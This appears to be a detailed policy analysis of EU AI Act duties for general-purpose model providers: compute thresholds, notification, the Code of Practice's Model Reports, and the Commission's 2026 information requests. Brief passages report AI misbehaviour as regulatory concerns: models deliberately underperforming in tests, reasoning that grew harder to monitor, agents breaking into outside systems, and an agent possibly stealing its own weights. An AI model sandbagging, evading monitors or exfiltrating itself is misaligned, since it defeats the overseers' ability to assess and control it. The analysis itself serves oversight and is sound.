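| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the provider discarded | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters are merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
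| Experiments that improve the model only through what the researchers learn | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It also counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, even though chips can perform low-precision arithmetic much faster than high-precision.

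The formula in the worked example suits standard "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. A provider can instead count from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve:

C = N × L × H × U

The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes 50% utilisation. At that rate, one chip performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the provider in the example would need roughly 23,400 chips. A company is unlikely to assemble that many without planning, which supports the assumption that providers know in advance.

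A provider may choose its own method of estimating training compute if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't matter for an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵, since even the low end, about 2.5 × 10²⁵, is above the 10²⁵ threshold. But a provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ may actually have used nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵. Providers have to document their assumptions, and an official who wanted to challenge an estimate would probably need access to the company's records.

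The same counting rules determine when a company that modifies somebody else's model has to notify. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the example, that limit would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the limit is a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The European Commission thought in 2025 that few modifications would be this large, and most companies that adapt a model for their own customers will never have to notify under Article 52.

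### What the notice contains, and what it leaves out

The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the requirement. The Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider reached that estimate, including any approximations. The provider sends this through EU SEND, a secure platform for submitting documents, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

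The notice does not have to include safety test results, a description of the safeguards or a planned release date. Often it couldn't, because the model does not exist yet. Companies that follow the Code of Practice give a fuller account of a model's risks separately, in the Model Report. The Act does not treat the notice as an application for permission, and the notice alone would give officials no basis for approving or refusing a model.

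Article 52 does not require the provider to wait after notifying the Commission, or the Commission to reply. The provider in the example could therefore file its notice on 15 March, hear nothing, train the model and release it in the summer without breaching the article.

Once notified, the AI Office knows that a large model is coming and can contact the provider before the model's release. In the guidelines, the European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation with providers" during training, partly to "ensure timely market placement" of compliant models. A provider that declines to cooperate informally loses no right to release its model, though people who suspect that the regime amounts to approval in practice might see the beginnings of an informal clearance here.

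### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider can argue in its notice that, "exceptionally", the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. Because the most advanced models keep improving, this argument might succeed today even if it would have failed for a similar model in 2024.

The burden of proof is on the provider, and the European Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It expects benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model just over it, trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, has a better chance than the one in the example.

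Early notification makes this harder. On 15 March the provider in the example has nothing to test, so it can offer only forecasts, such as extrapolations from smaller models. The Commission accepts forecasts, but Article 52 allows a provider to present its arguments "with its notification" and mentions no later opportunity. If the model turned out much weaker than planned, the provider might have to persuade the Commission to reopen the question, with no clear procedure for doing so.

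At this stage, the European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for a model to leave the systemic-risk class, even if the model refuses every question about weapons. A model that needs safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control. The provider can instead count them towards its duty to mitigate risks under Article 55.

Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. A rejection confirms that the model has counted as a systemic-risk model since it first met the condition, so a provider that stopped assessing risks while it waited would have been in breach during that time.

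If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the model stops being classified as having systemic risk on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

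The Commission's acceptance of a provider's arguments is the closest thing to a clearance in Article 52, but it only determines which duties apply. A provider whose arguments fail can still release its model if it meets the heavier duties. In merger control, a company that fails to persuade the authority may be unable to complete the deal.

### Designation without a notice

If the Commission learns that a provider failed to notify it of a systemic-risk model, it can designate the model itself and fine the provider for the missing notice. The provider's duties apply from the date the model met the condition for notification, so failing to notify does not delay them.

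It can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Several describe the model and its training:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or indications of it such as cost, time and energy use
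- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use

The other two criteria concern how widely people use the model. The Commission has to consider how many registered end-users it has and whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The annex presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That presumption applies to only one criterion, so a popular but weak model does not enter the class automatically.

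The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission has a lot of room for judgement. On AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, the Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive".

Designation mostly suits models already on sale, because officials cannot count business users before a release and will rarely have independent test results for a model only its developer has seen. For a model designated on the Annex XIII criteria, the heavier duties start when the provider hears of the decision. A company could therefore lawfully sell a very capable model for months without meeting those duties, if the model's training stayed under the threshold and the Commission was slow to notice.

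The provider of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to consider the request but can decline to reassess, and if it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Providers of models classified because they passed the compute threshold do not have this right. Article 52 lets them contest the classification only in the notice.

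### The public list

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first version. The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, sixteen months after the notification duty began.

The AI Office must nonetheless have some idea of which models belong on the list. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, put extra questions to providers of systemic-risk models. But without a list, a business that builds on a model has no official source for checking whether the model is in the class, and researchers cannot check whether a developer has failed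 to notify.

### How well the threshold picks out models

The best public substitute for a list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In a count up to about mid-2025, it identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10²⁵ operations. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out. Many of these are still in the transitional period for older models.

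The 33 models have little in common besides reaching the threshold. Inflection-2 barely reached it, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 46 times the threshold. The list also includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Few people would now call GPT-4 one of the most advanced models, but the presumption would apply to a new model trained with the same compute.

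Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, because developers often do not disclose enough. Epoch AI had to infer some models' compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could therefore be above or below the 10²⁵ threshold. This supports the complaint in the November open letter that too much depends on what providers report about themselves.

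The number of models over the threshold is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. It projects more than 200 by 2030. The central projection assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, so the leading models would exceed any fixed threshold by a further factor of ten roughly every 18 months.

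Requiring notice for too many models is tolerable, because filing a notice takes a provider very little work. Complying with Article 55 takes much more, and the AI Office's small staff must supervise each additional model. The Office could end up spending time on models that are years behind the most advanced ones.

Missing a capable model is worse, and training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI tested its method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, and estimated from benchmark scores that its training took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so the model was below the threshold but performed like one above it. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below the threshold.

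The rules for counting compute add to this problem. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the compute that went into the large model does not count towards the small one's total. A provider that planned to release its large model in the EU would already have notified the Commission of it, but the small model may need its own designation. The Commission also defines a model's lifecycle so broadly that it is unclear whether a provider's own distilled model is a separate model.

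Only some of the compute used after pre-training counts. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, counts because it updates the model's parameters. The compute a finished model uses to reason through a question does not count, because it is not part of training. This reasoning can greatly improve the model's answers, so Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their scores. Two models with identical notices could differ widely in what they can do, depending on how long users let them reason.

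The Commission can fix some of this by delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to change the threshold or add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Much of the groundwork exists. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated outside experts working on how to classify models, and published six reports from the work (JRC (2025)).

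Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10²⁵.

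A threshold of 10²⁶ would at first shrink the class to very few models. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed it. The higher threshold would also exclude models that use compute more efficiently, unless the Commission used benchmarks to identify them. But a provider can calculate compute before training starts, whereas it needs at least a partly trained model to run a benchmark. If notices depended on benchmark scores, they would probably identify dangerous models more accurately but reach the AI Office later, with less time left before release.

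## What a provider must file by the time of release

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to test it, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, expands these four duties into forty pages of commitments. It also adds a report on the model and a date by which the AI Office should have it, neither of which Article 55 mentions.

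A company that signs the chapter agrees to write two main documents. Its Safety and Security Framework describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. A Model Report explains why the company thinks a particular model is safe enough to release.

### The framework

The framework must explain how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the company normally defines "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, and describes the safeguards a model would need at each. For cyberattacks, a company might set one tier at finding flaws in ordinary software and a higher one at breaking into well-defended networks without human help. At least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

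The provider must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to release models and, if so, how. A provider could apparently answer that they have no influence.

The provider must approve its framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework. The provider in the earlier example sent its notice on 15 March, so it would need an approved framework by 12 April, less than two weeks into training. The AI Office would have access about a week later. If a provider released a model soon after its notice, the Office might have the framework for only a week before the release.

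The provider sets its criteria before it has most of the test results, so officials can later check whether it kept to them. It may change the criteria, but it must record how and why. It must also review the framework at least once a year and identify any cases where it did not follow the framework.

### Assessing the risks

Before releasing a model, the company must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; mass manipulation; and loss of human control. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

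The provider then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. An estimate may be a range of probabilities attached to a sum in euros, or a word such as "moderate", so officials may find it hard to compare two companies' reports.

Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming in tests. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A company that follows the chapter will therefore often spend four weeks or more on testing before a release, even if the AI Office never contacts it.

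### The company's decision to proceed

Under the Code, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The company decides this itself, using the criteria in its own framework. It has to add a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or users get round the safeguards. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

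The chapter also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines in detail. A company can comply by making an executive, such as its head of product, responsible for managing the risk. Another executive, who does not run research or products, must monitor that work, and a board committee must oversee it. The executive managing the risk can therefore be the person who most wants to launch the model, which is presumably why the chapter requires the other two roles.

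Martino Lena objects that companies have to justify their criteria but can largely decide what counts as an adequate justification. For instance, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it scored refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done what it declined to do. This is cautious because it may overstate the model's abilities. The Code tells companies to give testers the resources to find refusals that artificially lower a model's scores, but it doesn't prescribe how to score them. Another company could handle refusals differently, report lower scores and still argue that it had followed the Code.

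### When outsiders must test the model

In addition to running its own tests, the company must normally have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially or answer to its management. The company must give them adequate time and access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards.

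A company can skip external testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that it or another provider has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A company could not use this exception for cyber risk if its model clearly advanced the state of the art in hacking.

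The company can also go without external evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse because the company judges who is qualified, although it must defend that judgement in the Model Report.

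Companies choose their own evaluators. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not get access to the two companies' new models. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the model's release, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators. Withholding a model from the institute does not in itself breach the Code, because no particular evaluator has a right to test.

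Evaluators cannot veto a release either. The company only has to describe in its Model Report whether and how their findings affected its decision.

### The Model Report and its deadlines

The Model Report contains the company's full case for releasing the model, including a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must provide all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. It must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, and attach any available reports from external evaluators.

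Another part is the model specification, which describes how the company intends the model to behave and which topics it should refuse to discuss. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* treats this as a formal version of what developers increasingly do already, with examples such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. The AI Office may therefore get its best early description of a new model from the report on the previous one.

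| Document | When the company must finish it | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release | Within five business days of internal approval |
| Model Report | Before release | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days late under certain conditions |
| Update for a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed model is available | Within five business days of internal approval |
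| Update for another reason, such as a serious incident | Within a reasonable time | Within five business days of internal approval |
| Regular update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

A provider may file the Model Report late only if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report "without delay". The interim report must justify the decision to proceed and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it does not have to contain the test results. If the provider in the example released its model on 1 July, officials might know its reasons that day but not see the test results until about 22 July. The same extension applies to updates.

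Many launches require at most an update to an existing Model Report, because companies often improve a model they have already released and market the result under a new name. The European Commission treats such a version as the same model. The company must finish the updated report before the launch, but the AI Office may receive it up to five business days after the company approves it. People could therefore be using a much more capable version for most of a week before officials see the updated report.

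### What happens if the AI Office does not respond

A signatory to the Code can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to respond to its Model Report, because neither the Act nor the Code makes the release depend on that response. Signatories must provide the report "by the time they place a model on the market", so one could file it in the morning and release the model that afternoon.

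The Code defines a "confirmed" framework or report as one that "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". These approvals come from within the company, not from officials, because the company describes in its own framework how it will determine that an updated framework is confirmed.

The wording on reference models also requires only that the AI Office receive a report, not that it accept it. Before a company can use a newly assessed model as the safe benchmark for a later one, it must have completed a full risk assessment and the AI Office must have "received its Model Report". The text allows late reports expressly "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", which gives the launch date priority over the filing.

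The AI Office's opinion does matter when a company wants to file late. If the Office doubts the company's good faith, the company must deliver the full report by the time of release, even if that means postponing the launch to finish it. Once it delivers the report, the company can launch without waiting for officials to read it.

Companies that did not sign the Code of Practice face the closest thing to an approval rule. According to the European Commission, they must argue that their methods of compliance are adequate, "for assessment by the European Commission". Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance requires them to delay a release until that assessment is complete. A negative assessment could lead to enforcement, but companies do not need a permit to release a model.

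The supervision view is right about the law on this point. Nothing in the Code prevents companies from treating the AI Office as an approving authority by sending drafts early and waiting for comments. The November open letter's concern about timing is justified, because a company can lawfully keep its most important evidence from officials until launch day.

### Who signed and what signing changes

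In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported about 26 signatories in August 2025. Withdrawals could explain the drop, since signatories may leave at any time, but so could mergers or a different way of counting.

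Most of these companies probably do not have a systemic-risk model. The chapter's chairs assumed that the duties for such models would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

According to Newswav, Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken the wrong approach to AI. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, also complained of legal uncertainties and of measures beyond the Act's scope, according to the website Model Safeguards. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list either.

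The Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Signatories can also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. But by the Code's own terms, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that do not follow the Code of Practice must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures. The Commission may also send these providers more requests for information and ask more often for access to their models for evaluation, because it knows less about how they comply.

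The Commission also expects companies that did not sign the Code to report proactively, though it has not given them the Code's deadlines. Article 55 requires these companies to assess and mitigate their models' risks, but they have no fixed duty to send the AI Office a Model Report by release.

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder and said it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Meta published no benchmarks to support the claim. Constantin notes that publishing the model's weights could free Meta from some of its documentation duties, but that exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. If Muse Wonder is as good as Meta claims and Meta offers it in the EU, it is presumably a systemic-risk model, and Meta would have to meet every obligation in Article 55 whether or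 not it publishes the weights.

### Is the Code really voluntary?

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The accusation has some merit, because Article 55 binds every provider of a systemic-risk model but gives little detail on what counts as adequate testing or mitigation, and the Code provides that detail with the Commission's endorsement. A company that rejects the Code must still explain how it complies, probably by comparing its practices with the Code's, and will then get more questions than its competitors. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect smaller fines.

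The AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, fit this account. Mätzler infers from them that the Office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If officials assess every provider against the same chapters, the main effect of refusing to sign is more paperwork for the provider.

Defenders of the Code can reply that the pressure comes from the Act, which would bind these companies even if nobody had written a code. Without one, they would have to guess what the Commission considered adequate. It is also reasonable to ask more questions of a company that has disclosed less. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta has for more than a year while continuing to release models. A company outside the Code can use a different testing method or schedule if it persuades the Commission that the result is adequate.

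The critics are probably right that the Code's content has become the standard even for companies that never agreed to it. But this does little to show that companies need approval to release a model. Even if the EU made the whole Code compulsory, each company would still decide for itself whether its model was safe enough.

### How complete the reports have been

The public has no direct evidence of how complete the Model Reports are. Companies send them to the AI Office in confidence, and as of early December 2026 the Office does not appear to have published any assessment of them. The Code requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it lets them remove sensitive commercial information.

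The Commission may have allowed some early reports to be incomplete. It said in 2025 that it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them to implement the rest. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports OpenAI's own account, from July 2026, of how its safety work matches the Code.

Public documentation offers an indirect measure of what providers file. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored the documentation of 50 models for completeness, using an automated system that required several language models to agree. Safety evaluations and critical risks made up 45% of the score. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour by models, followed by hallucinations and child safety.

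These scores are a weak guide to what the confidential reports contain. A company may tell the AI Office far more than it tells the public. The study's scoring criteria also come partly from Annex IV of the Act, which lists the documentation required for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. Still, deception is directly relevant to the risk of losing control of a model, so a similar gap in a Model Report would be serious.

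A complete report can also describe a troubling decision. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI disclosed in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment as a safeguard. The Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of what a Model Report should cover, so OpenAI should have told the AI Office about it by the time of release. Uuk writes that in November 2026 the Commission nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The companies' Model Reports may have left something out, or officials may have wanted more detail.

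## Requests for documents and information

If officials have questions about a notice or a Model Report, the Commission can demand answers under Article 91 of the Act. It first used this power in August 2026, three weeks after gaining it. A request does not require the provider to stop selling a model or delay a launch while it prepares its answers.

### What the Commission can ask for

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documentation providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, along with any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation should already exist, so a provider could send it within days. Additional information may take longer, because staff might have to write new explanations or find the raw results behind a figure in a Model Report. Officials would struggle to justify a question about next year's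 prices, but they could ask how a company protects its model weights, since Article 55 requires that protection.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum time for a reply. A company can answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they send.

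Only the provider or its representative has to answer a request. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, interview people who consent, and inspect a company's premises. The AI Act gives it none of these powers over providers of general-purpose models. An official who doubts an answer can ask again or evaluate the model, and a whistleblower may come forward, but the official cannot search the company's files. The November open letter's complaint about self-declaration also applies to these answers, although misleading officials in a formal reply carries more legal risk than exaggerating in a blog post.

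Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. This could save time, since officials who don't know how a company keeps its test records may ask for the wrong ones. But providers have no right to a dialogue, and the Act sets no penalty for providers that decline one.

The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request. It has to give reasons, and the Commission can still refuse to send one. The legal test is different here, because the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, rather than for assessing whether a provider complies. Those tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. The panel could therefore seek evidence that a model is dangerously good at something even if nobody suspects its provider of breaking a rule. (Article 91 refers to the tasks "under Article 68(2)", apparently a drafting slip, since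 that paragraph is about who can sit on the panel and the tasks are in the next one.)

A separate 2025 regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*, sets out the procedure. Panel members who want to see data must first declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it confidential, according to a recital on Springlex (2025). The AI Office can refuse the request if it foresees a security risk. There is no public sign that the panel has used this procedure.

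### Trade secrets

Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets, so a provider cannot refuse to answer just because the answer is commercially sensitive. Officials must keep such information confidential under Article 78. Confidentiality is especially important for AI companies because a full description of how a company protects its model weights would be very useful to someone trying to steal them.

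The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed rules that apply once the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine. The rules deal with the conflict that arises when a company accused of a breach needs to see the evidence, but some of it may be its competitors' secrets.

If one developer tells the Commission how it tests its models for cyberattack abilities, and the Commission later cites that answer in a case against a rival with weaker tests, the rival receives a copy with the secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the rival must name in advance, can normally read the original but may not tell their client what is in it. If one of them takes a job with a company in the same market during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must inform the Commission. In exceptional cases,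 the Commission can withhold a document even from these lawyers and experts. Nobody gets access to the file until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings.

If a developer voluntarily supplies documents that end up in proceedings, the regulation treats the developer as having agreed that the Commission may grant this kind of access. Handing over documents informally therefore gives the developer no extra protection.

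### Simple requests and binding decisions

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". The phrase has a settled meaning in other EU laws. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask for information either by simple request or by decision. It cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request, only for answering one incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly. If the Commission asks by decision, the company has to reply, and the Commission can also fine it for not replying. The company can challenge the decision in court.

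In March 2024, the Commission asked Bing, Microsoft's search engine, about the risks of its generative AI functions but got no response, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*. On 17 May, it followed up with a legally binding request, giving Bing until 27 May to answer or face possible sanctions.

The AI Act is less clear about whether a provider can be fined for ignoring a request. Article 91 mentions only "requests", and its list of what they must contain closely resembles the Digital Services Act's list for simple requests. A request must state the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it need not mention fines for failing to reply. Yet Article 91 also requires the provider to supply the information, and the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with a request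 as grounds for a fine. Read literally, this would allow the Commission to fine a provider for ignoring even a first request.

The Commission seems to be following the gentler, two-step procedure. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company if it still does not respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which carried an interview with Virkkunen two days after the first requests went out. A fine for not answering would also be hard to defend if the letter warned only about inaccurate answers. But the courts have not ruled on this, and a provider that ignored a simple request would be taking a risk for little benefit.

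The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives a false or incomplete answer, up to the same maximum as for breaking the Act's main duties. A careful company that makes an honest mistake should therefore be safe from a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. It may also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect information, so a misleading answer can have consequences much later.

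### The August 2026 safety requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Some coverage suggests they were sent a week later. For example, The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports a Commission statement of 1 September, but Virkkunen had already discussed the requests publicly by then.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither "humans nor AI" could steal a model. Until recently, a regulator would have asked only about theft by humans. But AI agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer, so it is reasonable to ask whether an agent could also steal a model's weights, perhaps its own.

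The Commission also asked how much access developers give external evaluators and what developers do with outside safety recommendations. The Code of Practice leaves companies a lot of freedom on both points, so officials could use answers from several developers to compare how much difference outside testing makes.

Finally, the Commission asked how developers monitor how their models are used after release. For instance, a company might describe how it looks for customers using its model to write malware and what it does when it finds them.

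As Virkkunen described them, the questions concern how a company manages safety in general. None appears to require a company to justify a planned launch, and the one about monitoring makes sense only for a model already in use. This fits the view of the regime as supervision after notification. However, the Commission has not published the questions, and individual requests may have gone further. Mätzler writes that the requests were less simple than their title suggested and that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

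### The copyright requests

The Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright law. According to Euractiv, it chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. Until then, many developers had published summaries with little detail or none.

A missing summary is one of the easiest breaches to find, since anyone can check the company's website. Some companies that receive a request may have a valid reason for not publishing one. The transitional period for older models may still cover them, or they may not offer a model in the EU.

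Sources disagree about whether the figure of 30 refers only to copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Both accounts could be accurate if every company got the copyright questions and only some got the safety questions. Mätzler's description of a general request with extra questions for systemic-risk providers supports this reading. If so, far fewer than 30 companies could have had to explain their safety measures.

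### Why some providers did not get a request

Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some for months. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave a similar account. Most of the requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick that relays an Agence Europe report.

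Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included some developers of the "most advanced" models but did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In September, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests.

A company that received a request in August was therefore not necessarily under suspicion, and may just have been slow to answer emails. Nor could a company conclude from not receiving one that officials were satisfied with its safety measures.

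Choosing recipients this way gives companies a reason to talk to the AI Office early, because those that do may avoid a formal demand backed by fines. This lends only limited support to the view that the regime amounts to approval in practice, since the benefit is less paperwork and a company that stays silent can still release its models.

The drawback of this approach for the Commission is that informal answers may carry less legal weight, and some of the companies it knows best are probably among those with the most capable models. Article 101 mentions misleading information directly after requests under Article 91, so the fine for misleading information probably covers only answers to formal requests. A developer that played down a problem in an informal meeting might face no penalty for doing so, unless the problem was itself a breach.

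Before enforcement began, Christoph suggested that the AI Office could ask every signatory of the Code to show how it was meeting its commitments. This would have produced formal answers from all of them and revealed gaps before they became accepted practice. But the office was small and would have had a lot to read, including much that it presumably already knew.

After informal contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents by mid-October because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Reliable reports have named no other recipients.

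### Replies and deadlines

The Commission does not appear to have published the deadline for the August requests or the replies. Under the Digital Services Act, it gave companies about three weeks to answer one large round of requests and gave Bing ten days to answer a binding request. On a similar schedule, the AI Office would have received most of its answers by the end of September.

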